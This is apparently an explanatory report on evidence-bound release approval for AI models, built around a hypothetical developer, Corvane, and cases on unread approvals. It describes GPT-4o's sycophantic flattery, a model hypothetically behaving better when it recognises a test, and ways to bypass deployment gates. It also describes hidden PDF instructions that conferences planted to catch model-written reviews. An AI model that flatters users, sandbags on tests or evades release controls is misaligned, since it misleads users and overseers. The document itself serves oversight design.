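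A developer could also turn a tested model into a more capable agent by changing its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A proposal posted with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would have developers commit to both their checkpoints and their scaffolds with an independent body. It would also require approval of each system before deployment, including internal use.

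### Emergency releases

Most emergencies call for switching a model off, tightening a filter or returning to an earlier approved version. None of these should require new signatures, and the gate should never delay a shutdown. Emergencies are harder to handle when the fix is itself an untested version.

Suppose that on Saturday 5 December, Corvane learns that attackers are using the app to read other customers' files. A revised system prompt stops the attack, but the required tests would take until Monday. Taking the app offline would be safest, but several hospitals depend on it. Corvane's rules allow the heads of safety and security to sign an exception together. The exception lists the revised version's digest, the incident, the brief tests they have run and an expiry time 72 hours away. The gate logs the exception at 14:10 and then deploys the version.

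On Monday the evaluators finish the sabotage and jailbreak tests, and the three approvers decide whether to sign an ordinary approval. If they haven't signed by 14:10 on Tuesday, the exception lapses and the app goes offline rather than reverting to the previous version, which still has the flaw. The two people who signed the exception can't renew it. Within two weeks, someone who had no part in the decision reviews whether the emergency was real and whether an approved version would have been good enough, and records the findings in the log.

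The exception in annawang's proposal is stricter because the developer can't grant it. The auditor may release one named checkpoint early, only to respond to a specific incident, and a standards body or legislature later confirms or revokes the decision. This prevents a company from treating a competitor's launch as an emergency. It also requires an auditor who is available outside business hours, so it would be sensible to let the company handle prompts and filters and leave new weights to the auditor.

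### Ways around the gate

Someone could bypass the gate by running a usable copy of the weights on a machine outside its control. The copy might be in a research cluster, a backup, an old service that nobody retired, or a partner's data centre, as in Microsoft's reported test in India. Corvane can encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key only to a server with a current permit. OpenAI adopted encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. Even with encryption, an administrator on a server that has decrypted the weights may be able to copy them.

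Every day, Corvane looks for side routes by comparing the digests of the models running on all its machines with the release entries in the log. A digest without an entry is the clearest sign of a side route. Other signs are heavy use of AI chips that no logged deployment or training run accounts for, and an unexplained transfer of about a terabyte, the size of the weights.

Administrators can also switch the gate off, since somebody has to be able to repair it. This power is easy to overlook. GitHub's rules for protecting code, for example, don't apply to a project's administrators by default. Corvane requires two people from different teams to approve any change to the gate, and logs a hash of the gate's software after each change. No AI agent that deploys models may have administrator rights over the gate. Warning signs include a software hash that doesn't match the log and a gap in the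 gate's hourly status entries.

A disabled gate may keep writing normal status entries, so Corvane also tests the gate. Once a month, staff submit two small, harmless models, one with no approval and one with an approval in which they have changed a single character. The gate should refuse both. These tests reassure Corvane's management, but people outside the company would need to inspect the gate or trust someone who had.

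Exceptions can become routine without anyone breaking a rule. If Corvane makes forty changes in a quarter, one or two emergency releases would be normal, but ten would suggest that the ordinary process is too slow or that staff are avoiding it. The log helps show which. Exceptions for small prompt changes spread over the quarter suggest slow testing, which Corvane can fix by hiring evaluators or automating more of the tests. Exceptions that cluster in the week before a product launch, repeat the same reason or have overdue reviews suggest avoidance. Corvane's rules therefore suspend emergency releases, except those responding to attacks in progress, until the overdue reviews are finished.

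## Do approvers read what they sign?

Any of Corvane's three approvers could have signed on 11 November without opening a file, because the signing token needs only a hash. An *unread approval*, one signed by someone who hasn't examined the evidence it cites, would pass all seven of the release gate's checks.

No approver can read everything. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, might be 200 pages long and take ten hours to read at three minutes a page. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites an average speed of 238 words a minute for adults reading nonfiction, so a 700-word page takes about three minutes even without stopping to study a table. If the tests behind the system card produced 20,000 transcripts, reading those at two minutes each would take about 667 more hours, or nearly 17 working weeks.

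Corvane's first approver had about five and a half office hours to read the final evidence, between the closing of the bundle on Tuesday at 14:12 and the first signature on Wednesday at 10:40. The timestamps prove that the evidence was complete for at least 19 hours and 39 minutes before anyone signed, but that includes a night. An approver who opened a 200-page report as soon as it was final would have been little more than halfway through by the first signature. She might have read drafts the week before, but then she would have to trust that nothing important had changed.

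Approvers therefore depend on summaries, and it matters who read what. Suppose an AI grader scores all 20,000 transcripts, evaluators read 400 of them, and the lead evaluator writes a 60-page report. The head of safety spends three hours reading the report and the chair of the board's safety committee reads a two-page memo, but their signatures look equally strong in the approval record.

It also matters whether a reader can trace each summary back to the raw results. Anyone with access to the bundle can recompute "3 of 40 biology tasks" from the scores in file 1, but a sentence such as "the model did not appear to be holding back" can't be checked this way because it rests on the judgment of whoever read the transcripts. If the two-page memo isn't in the bundle, the Merkle root doesn't cover it. The board member would then have signed for a report she never saw, based on a memo that somebody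 could later rewrite.

Even an approver with enough time to read the evidence may misunderstand it, for example by taking a low score as reassuring when it counts only the tasks an agent completed in all three attempts. Or she may understand a warning and overrule it. Evidence from other fields mostly concerns people who didn't read, because a computer can log how long someone had a document open but not how they interpreted it.

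### Search warrants in Utah

The best measurements come from judges reviewing warrant applications. In the United States, police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer swears a written statement of the facts, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause. Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when the judge first opens the affidavit and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these records for 33,465 reviews by 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

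| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Judges approved over 93% of warrants on first submission and over 98% eventually. They finished 3,684 reviews, more than a tenth of the total, within a minute each. The recorded times are upper limits on reading time, because they include any time a judge spent editing the warrant or answering the telephone.

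A typical approval took three minutes, which was enough time to read the facts in a typical affidavit. The median affidavit is only 979 words long, and much of it is standard text. The researchers used a language model to pick out the factual parts, which had a median length of 465 words and take about two minutes to read at ordinary speed.

The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. The researchers separately examined 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and the formulaic requests for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers. The median review in this group lasted 43 seconds, and the median affidavit contained 438 words of facts. A judge would have to read about 610 words a minute to finish in that time, and that leaves no time for the clicks needed to issue the warrant. Review time was also almost unrelated to affidavit length, with a correlation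 of 0.069 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation stayed near zero when the researchers counted only the facts.

Utah's judiciary rejects the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, that the researchers hadn't made the corrections it suggested, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the judiciary's is a mean and the study's is a median, and a few affidavits left open for hours raise the mean a great deal. After the researchers removed the 17 longest reviews, the study's mean was about nine minutes.

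Fast approval didn't usually mean a bad warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with thin or missing grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from both people in the car, without explaining what the DNA would show. The judge may have skipped that affidavit or read it and missed the gap, and the approved warrant would look the same either way.

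### Foreclosure affidavits

American banks provided a cruder example. In 23 states and jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home, and it often submits an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010, allegations emerged that employees were signing these affidavits in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD) then examined the five largest servicers (the companies that collect payments) of federally insured mortgages: Ally, Bank of America, CitiMortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

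According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), employees at all five mortgage servicers routinely swore to facts they hadn't checked. A team leader at Ally testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day, and up to 10,000 a month. Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Some had the title "vice president of loan documentation", but their only duty was to sign. In a separate review of Wells Fargo, the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) examined 21 loans, and every one had an affidavit that the signer hadn't verified. The sample was too small and informal to give a rate for the whole bank, but chance is an unlikely explanation for finding the problem in all 21 loans.

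Some of the affidavits were also wrong. At Bank of America and Chase, the inspector general found debts that were unsupported or added up incorrectly. In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. Its terms require signers to have reviewed reliable evidence and to have personal knowledge of what they swear to.

The affidavits already included a claim of personal knowledge, so Corvane would gain little from adding "I have read the evidence" to its approval record. The notaries were supposed to watch people sign, but at three of the companies they routinely stamped documents without doing so, and some at Wells Fargo stamped documents that nobody had signed. A company secretary who witnesses every release approval could slip into the same habit. The team leader's signatures alone would not have revealed his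 practice, which came out when he had to answer questions under oath about how he worked.

### Software code review

Programmers on GitHub approve each other's changes through a system that closely resembles evidence-bound approval. Each revision of a program has an identifier computed by hashing its contents, and an approval names the revision it covers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how such approvals worked in practice at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, where Manji was the technical lead. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main program, excluding automatic updates, had a valid approval of the exact revision from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account.

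Over a slightly longer period, agents submitted all 86 approvals from Manji's account. Some passed on Manji's own decisions. Manji left others to agents told to look for faults, and kept no record of which were which. A signed log would have recorded these approvals accurately, but it couldn't have shown whether a person had looked at the code. This is one tiny company, but few managers have described their own approvals so frankly.

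Larger studies suggest that the problem grows as there is more work to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026 and follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals with no comment. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, and the share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat. Either the reviewers were still catching the serious mistakes, or automated checks were.

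Two other studies measured review of changes written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 such changes, and visible human involvement in only 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time from proposing an agent's change to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. That interval includes time spent waiting, so it is only an upper limit on reading time, as with Corvane's timestamps. The increase might reflect more careful review or just a longer queue.

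### What you see is what you sign

An approver can read every word on the screen and still sign something else, because the signature covers bytes and the approver sees only software's rendering of them. Cryptographers call the ideal "what you see is what you sign". Landrock and Pedersen (1998) used that phrase, with a question mark, as the title of a paper.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because nobody ever sees the bits. They replace it with a condition that software could meet. Let F be everything the signer's computer does to turn a document into an image, and G what a later reader's computer does. The requirement is then

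F(document) means the same as G(document)

for every later reader, on any machine, at any time. The two images needn't be identical. A faxed order is still valid if the copy is blurry but readable. The signing device must also receive the same bytes as the screen.

Suppose Corvane stored its approval records as web pages that loaded the text of the conditions from a server. The signed bytes would contain only a link to that text. The head of safety could read "biology filter on for every request" and sign, and an auditor opening the same file a year later could see a weaker condition, even though the signature would still verify. Keeping the whole record as plain text avoids this.

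Long hashes cause a different problem, because people tend to compare only the first few characters. If the approver's screen shows a model digest as 9c07e1…, the visible part has 16^6, or about 17 million, possible values. Someone who wanted her to sign for a different model could add meaningless spaces to that model's system prompt until its digest began with the same six characters. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would probably find a match in a fraction of a second. The gate would then accept the substitute, since its full digest is the one she signed.

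### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by exploiting the difference between what signers saw on screen and what they signed. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required three signatures. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that the signers were the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives, and that the transfer looked like a routine one between the company's own accounts. Half an hour after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called to tell him the money was gone.

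Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the malicious code. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions. They altered the site so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the real transfer.
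2. It put the thieves' instruction in its place and sent that to the signer's device.
3. Once the signer had approved, it put the real transfer back on the website and kept the signature for the false one.

The executives almost certainly saw the correct transfer in their browsers. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said the site's address was genuine and the details on it looked right. The false instruction made the wallet run a program the thieves had written, which replaced the software controlling the wallet with their own.

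The devices that held the signing keys could have exposed the switch, because they received the false instruction. But they mostly displayed long strings of hexadecimal digits, which the executives who signed would probably not have understood. The clearest sign was a field for the type of operation, which contained a 1 instead of the usual 0. Even that might not have alarmed a careful signer, because Bybit had legitimately approved a similar operation in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and didn't check carefully. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise reports that they approved without verifying the full details on the device.

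Corvane's approvers face a milder version of this problem. They can't tell by looking at 5d3ab8… which evidence it stands for, so they have to trust software to connect the hash to the report on their screens. But they have more time than Bybit had. Corvane's model goes live almost 22 hours after the last signature, so an approver who checks the logged record on a different machine that afternoon can still stop a substitution.

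### When approvers know and release anyway

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong even though the people who decided to release it knew about the relevant concerns. The update made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

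OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launching the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone, but released it because of the favourable user results. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

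The decision-makers knew that the testers were uneasy without having to read more, but it is less clear whether they fully understood the evidence. The testers had complained about tone and style and hadn't named sycophancy, so the company overruled a vague warning about a problem it recognised only afterwards. This makes its choice look more reasonable. A company that stopped every launch when a tester felt uneasy would release very little, and approvers have authority so that they can weigh one kind of evidence against another.

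An evidence-bound approval of the update would have passed verification. It would have been useful afterwards only if someone had recorded the testers' impressions in the bundle, and a remark that a model feels off is easy to leave out of a collection of scores and transcripts. The public knows about the testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to describe them. The company has since promised to let such doubts block a launch even when user trials look good.

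### Would a few executives read more carefully?

There are good reasons to think AI approvers would read what they sign. A signer at Ally handled up to 10,000 affidavits a month, while the head of an AI company might approve a dozen important releases a year. The bank employees often had no relevant training and no duties beyond signing, whereas a head of safety knows the subject, can question the evaluators, and can refuse to sign. Executives also risk their own reputations if a launch goes badly. For these reasons, the foreclosure cases apply least well here. They show that a signature can mean very little, but not how often this is true when the signer is senior.

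People adjust their effort to the task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in projects that sometimes skip review, 69% of AI agents' changes to test code were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Utah's judges took a median of 1 minute 58 seconds to approve warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, and 3 minutes 11 seconds for other warrants.

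But judges didn't always spend longer when the stakes were higher. The same judges spent a median of 3 minutes 17 seconds on warrants for violent crime and 3 minutes 22 seconds on those for property crime. The number of warrants doesn't explain their speed either. In 2019 the state's eight judicial districts received about 37 warrant applications a day, and each district typically had one judge on call. That averages four to five per judge, or about 15 minutes' work at the median pace, although busy districts would have had more. The judges also handled arrests, bail and protective orders during their week on call, but a chief executive is at least as busy.

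The judges had it easier in one respect, because they gained nothing from approving a search. Executives who approve a release often want it to happen and may have announced the date. Both groups hear mainly from people who want approval. Police apply for a warrant without the suspect present, and the customers or bystanders whom a model might harm don't attend release meetings. Corvane's head of safety and independent board member partly make up for this, as long as they read the material themselves.

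The Bybit case is the closest match in seniority. Three executives, including the chief executive, each had to approve a very large transfer, and none of them stopped it. The transfer they were shown looked routine. This suggests that how familiar a request looks matters more than the approver's rank, though an attack designed to deceive the signers is an unusually hard test of attention.

Nobody appears to have published data on how long AI executives spend reading what they approve. They probably spend several hours on a major new model, mostly on summaries and questions, so misunderstanding or overruling the evidence is a bigger danger than never opening it. They are more likely to approve smaller updates without reading the reports. If Corvane makes forty changes in a quarter and each comes with a forty-page report, reading them all would take each approver 80 hours, or two working weeks.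 Small updates can still do harm, as OpenAI's April change to GPT-4o did, although the company had expected it to be fairly subtle.

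## Making unread approvals harder and easier to detect

Corvane can make it harder to pretend to read the evidence than to read it, and can keep records that expose some approvers who pretend anyway. However, no record can show that an approver understood the evidence.

### A minimum reading time

The easiest measure is a compulsory wait between the delivery of the evidence and the first signature. The release gate can enforce it because the bundle has a timestamp and the approval record contains a beacon pulse from shortly before the signing. Corvane adds an eighth check, which requires the pulse to come at least 24 hours after the timestamp. The November approval would have failed this check because the gap was only 19 hours and 39 minutes. The approvers would have had to wait until 14:21 on Wednesday, and the model could still have launched on Thursday.

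American drug companies work under a similar rule. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, covers electronic records that companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration. It requires audit trails that record the time of every entry and, where appropriate, software checks that enforce the order of steps.

Corvane also keeps the bundle in a document system that records who opens which file and copies each entry to the append-only log. If the head of safety signs without opening file 5, the log shows it. She might have read a printout, so Corvane records printed copies too.

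An approver can defeat both measures by opening the report, leaving it unread and signing the next day. Utah's warrant review times were upper limits on the time spent reviewing for the same reason. A long access time doesn't show that the approver read the report, but an access time of four minutes shows that she didn't read a 60-page report. The wait also helps an approver who wants to read, because colleagues have no reason to press her to sign that night if the gate would refuse the signature. Tracking her scrolling or eye movements would add little and cause resentment.

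A corrected bundle restarts the one-day waiting period, which is long when only twelve scores have changed. Software can compare the original and corrected manifests and shorten the wait using a formula that Corvane set in advance.

### Written reasons and random questions

A written statement asks more of an approver than waiting does. Each approver writes down which result worries her most, where it is in the bundle and why she would release the model anyway. She does this before seeing the others' statements. The worst result is the important part, because anybody can find a favourable number on the first page of a report. The chair of the board's safety committee might have written in November:

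"The model fully answered the second jailbreak in File 5. Our filter scores the request 0.45 and blocks anything above 0.30, so this release depends on the filter. An attack that scores below 0.30 would change my mind."

Anyone with the bundle can check the figures, and the last sentence commits her to a position if such an attack is found in January. A statement like "I have reviewed the results and consider the remaining risk acceptable" could be written about any model.

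An approver could still have copied the jailbreak she describes from a memo by the lead evaluator. Comparing the approvers' statements helps detect this. If all three describe the same transcript in nearly the same words, they probably had one source, although they might all have chosen that transcript because the result was obviously terrible. If they name different results, they can discuss them before they sign.

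Random questions are harder to prepare for. The evaluators write 100 questions about the bundle, keep them from the approvers and log a hash of the list. When an approver says she is ready, the next beacon pulse determines which five she must answer, so nobody can pick easy ones for her. Someone who doesn't report to her asks the questions in person, with no laptop or phone in the room.

Suppose the pass mark is four out of five, a careful reader answers nine questions in ten correctly, and a guess is right one time in four.

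| Share of the material read | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Half | 30% |
| All | 92% |

The test is good at catching approvers who have read nothing, but less good at catching those who have read half. It also fails 8% of careful readers, which is about three false alarms a year with three approvers and twelve releases. An approver who fails should therefore be asked to read more and answer new questions, not be accused of approving without reading.

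A lead evaluator could coach an approver on the likely questions. This is a limited concern, because an approver who can answer five random questions after a briefing has learned much of what she would have learned from reading. But she may remember the filter's limit without realising that the whole release depends on it, so the questioner should be free to ask what happens if the filter fails.

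Planting an error in the evidence would be a worse test of whether approvers read it, because people can read a document and still miss the error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted, though most of the reviewers had presumably read the paper they were reviewing.

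### When a language model writes the reasons

Written reasons used to be tedious to fake, because finding the worst result among 20,000 transcripts took most of the effort. A language model with access to the bundle can now search it and draft a statement with accurate file numbers. It can also answer the random questions if the approver takes them at her desk. So a specific and correct statement is much weaker evidence that the approver read the results than it used to be.

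Scientific peer review has the same problem on a far larger scale. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let some reviewers use language models in limited ways and barred the others from using them. To enforce the ban, the organisers adapted a method that Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah proposed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, where a person reading normally wouldn't see it, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review.

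Software drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026) put the chance of drawing any given pair at less than 1 in 10 billion, and the chance of one or more false accusations among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They also inspected every flagged review by hand. The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers.

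The trap missed most users of language models. It flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, even though the survey excluded people already caught. The first figure is a share of reviews and the second is a share of reviewers, and some respondents may have used a model only to understand the paper or polish their own wording. The organisers had never expected to catch most users. The trap works mainly on someone who gives a model the whole PDF and pastes its answer into the review.

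Reviewers can also find the trap. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw them when he converted a PDF to a Word document, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them. Auer complained that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship with reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write, so random pairs like ICML's are much safer evidence.

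Corvane could give each approver a reading copy of the report with its own hidden pair of phrases. It would have to make these copies after closing the bundle and log their hashes, or an approver could later argue that her copy differed from the evidence she signed for. The trap would catch an approver who pasted the report into a chatbot and copied out the reasons, but not one who rewrote the chatbot's summary or signed without consulting anything. Three approvers and a dozen releases a year would produce 36 statements, so at ICML's rate the trap would catch somebody about once every two years, which isn't worth the loss of trust in such a small group.

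ICLR, a third AI conference, requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. That rule suits release approvals better than a ban, since perhaps only a model will read all 20,000 transcripts. A ban might not improve decisions either. In ICML's randomised experiment, papers received an average score of 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule. But many reviewers broke the rules, and the experiment didn't compare people who read the papers with people who didn't.

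Corvane therefore lets approvers search the evidence with a model, logs their prompts and the model's answers, and relies on the in-person conversation to find out what they know. It limits written reasons to 200 words and doesn't grade them on polish. Reviews under ICML's looser rule were about 7% longer and got slightly higher ratings from senior organisers, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

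### Dividing the evidence among named reviewers

No one person can read 667 hours of transcripts, so Corvane names one qualified reviewer for each of the five evaluations. Each reviewer reads the relevant part of the report, every transcript that the graders flagged, and 60 others that a beacon pulse selects after the bundle closes. At two minutes each, the 60 take two hours. If 5% of the transcripts in an evaluation have a visible defect, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95^60, or just under 5%.

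The reviewer writes a line about each transcript and signs a statement listing the transcripts' hashes. The approvers then cite the five statements in the approval record. An investigator who later finds a bad biology transcript can see whether anybody claimed to have read it.

Reviewers can sign off on work they haven't read as easily as approvers can, and they can use a language model to write their notes. But a reviewer who is assigned a few hours of reading can't claim that the task was impossible. A colleague can also check the work by rereading ten of the 60 transcripts and asking the reviewer about them.

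The greater danger is that a finding in one part undermines the conclusion of another and no reviewer notices. For example, the sabotage transcripts might suggest that the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. That would undermine the low biology score, but the biology reviewer never sees those transcripts and the sabotage reviewer has no reason to think about biology. Corvane needs one person, probably the head of safety, to read all five statements and consider what each finding implies for the others.

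### An assigned critic and recorded dissent

Approvers hear mainly from people who want to launch. Corvane can correct for this by assigning someone to argue against release. The critic gets the bundle when the approvers do and writes the best case for refusing, in no more than three pages. The approvers must answer each objection before they sign. Answering well is difficult without knowing the evidence, and the critic, who knows it, can tell the approvers when an answer doesn't address the objection.

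Before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, expert testers felt that something was slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy. A critic whose job was to build a case from that unease might have asked for a test of it.

The critic's role can easily become a formality. A chief executive can choose a mild critic, and colleagues can discount the argument because they know somebody had to make it. Approvers may read less because they trust the critic to find any problem. Corvane therefore draws the critic by lot from a pool of qualified staff and outside experts, and keeps the critic's pay independent of the launch. It also counts how often the critic's case changes a decision or a condition. If ten releases pass without a change, the board should ask whether approvers are considering the critic's arguments.

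Recorded dissent also lets people object without being assigned to. Any evaluator, reviewer or approver can file an objection directly in the log without going through a manager. The approval record must list the hash of every objection filed before the deadline, and the gate blocks the release if one is missing. This shows that the approvers had access to the objections. They could still paste a stock reply under each one, so each reply should name the result that answers the objection.

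An empty list may mean that staff agree with the release or that they are afraid to object. Lawyers may also advise them not to put doubts in writing, since a court could order the company to produce the log. Corvane gets more information by asking every evaluator, "Would you release this model now, and why?" A person who says no is then answering a routine question instead of raising a dispute. Evaluators can also answer confidentially to the independent board member.

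### Personal responsibility

Corvane could focus less on proving that approvers read what they sign and more on holding them accountable for it. EU medicine rules take roughly this approach. Before a company can sell a batch of medicine, an expert called a Qualified Person must certify that it meets legal and manufacturing standards. Until then the batch stays in quarantine, much as the release gate holds back a model.

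The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires the Qualified Person to have "detailed knowledge of the steps for which they are taking responsibility". The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things, which are that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records the certification. Trained staff or outside firms can carry out 21 other tasks, including checks of test results and investigations, but the Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". When several Qualified Persons share responsibility for a batch, a formally agreed document must define who is responsible for what.

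This standard is realistic for AI releases because it doesn't require the signer to examine everything. An approver at Corvane who hasn't read the transcripts should be able to say who did, how many they read, and why she trusts those readers.

Part 11 also requires companies to link each signature to its record, so that nobody can cut out or copy the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". A digital signature over the whole approval record meets a stricter standard. Each signature must also state its meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship, and this requirement is more useful to Corvane. The head of safety's signature could mean "I reviewed the five statements and the report", and the chief executive's "I approve on the head of safety's advice". The second statement could be true even if the chief executive never opened the bundle.

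Part 11 is weaker against bulk signing. Someone who signs several records in one session must enter both an identification code and a password for the first, but only one of the two for the rest. Corvane requires the token's PIN for every signature.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives personally responsible for company accounts by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that the Act makes knowing violations of a related certification a crime. An executive who signs without reading the report falsely claims to have reviewed it, even if they know of no falsehood in the report itself.

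The case of Marc Sherman shows how regulators can use such a claim. Sherman was chief executive of QSGI, a Florida company that sold used computer equipment. According to *In the Matter of Marc Sherman* (2015), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), QSGI's report for 2008 stated that he had taken part in evaluating its financial controls. The SEC found that he hadn't, that he was unfamiliar with the criteria the report named, and that he either knew his certifications were false or was reckless in not knowing.

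Sherman settled six years after the first false report, without admitting or denying the findings. He paid $7,500 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The former chief financial officer had agreed to pay $23,000 and accept a similar ban (SEC, 2014). The SEC also found that Sherman had hidden inventory problems from the auditors, so the case wasn't only about whether he had read what he signed. A sentence claiming personal review doesn't prove that the review happened, as the foreclosure affidavits showed, but it gives an investigator a specific claim to disprove.

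A British case more closely resembles a model release. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. Online, telephone and branch services failed almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had attested that the supplier, a company in the same group as the bank, was ready.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's attestation covered the supplier's readiness in one paragraph, which relied on a letter from the supplier dated 5 April. The letter gave early results, noted that some tests were unfinished, and referred to confirmations that the supplier had received or expected from its own suppliers. Those confirmations contained caveats. The supplier finished the remaining tests on 17 April. Abarca didn't attach the letter to his attestation,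 and the board's papers didn't include it.

The regulator fined Abarca £81,620, after a discount for settling, for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. It found that he had relied on the letter without enough investigation or challenge, not that he had left it unread. An evidence-bound approval would have exposed part of the weakness, because a letter dated 5 April can't contain the hash of results finished on 17 April.

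Studies of how such duties change behaviour have had mixed results. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* found that abnormal accruals fell significantly in the first year that Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Abnormal accruals are accounting adjustments that a company's circumstances don't explain, and they may indicate manipulated profits. Auditors also issued significantly more qualified reports, in which they express a reservation about the accounts.

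The United States instead required audit firms to disclose the partner's name on a form. *What's in a Name?*, by Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright, compared affected companies with control groups, including companies that already disclosed the name. It found that any immediate effect was limited, and CFO Dive quotes the researchers as "unable to detect a significant change" in audit quality from the rule. Signing may affect people more than being named does, but the two countries and studies differ in other ways.

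Britain's regime for senior bank managers, under which the regulator fined Abarca, looks successful in surveys. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* reports that about 95% of 120 firms said it had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. *PRA Report*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that the regulator received only 16 notifications of conduct breaches by senior managers in about four and a half years, when there were about 7,850 approved posts. The low number could reflect either good behaviour or reluctance to report senior managers.

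Formal compliance can also protect the person at the top. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the threshold for an exemption under Sarbanes-Oxley. After correcting published accounts, the exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executives than the companies that had to comply. There was no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly connected to the accounts. The researchers attribute this pattern to the law's "certification effect", which shields companies that comply. A complete set of signatures could similarly protect Corvane's approvers, so after a bad release the board should ask what each signer relied on. A signer who may have to answer for the release also has a good reason to put her doubts in writing.

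### A decision that came before the evidence

All these measures can fail against an approver who has already decided. A chief executive who decided in September to launch can still wait 24 hours in November, read every page, answer five questions and sign a thoughtful statement. The record would accurately show that the executive read the results, even though no result would have changed the decision.

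Investigators can look for commitments that the company made before the results existed. OpenAI's invitations to the GPT-4o launch party are one example. Other examples would be a contract that promises customers access on a fixed date, a reservation for thousands of AI chips, or a press release that already includes the safety committee's approval. A signature minutes after the results also suggests that the signer may not have read them.

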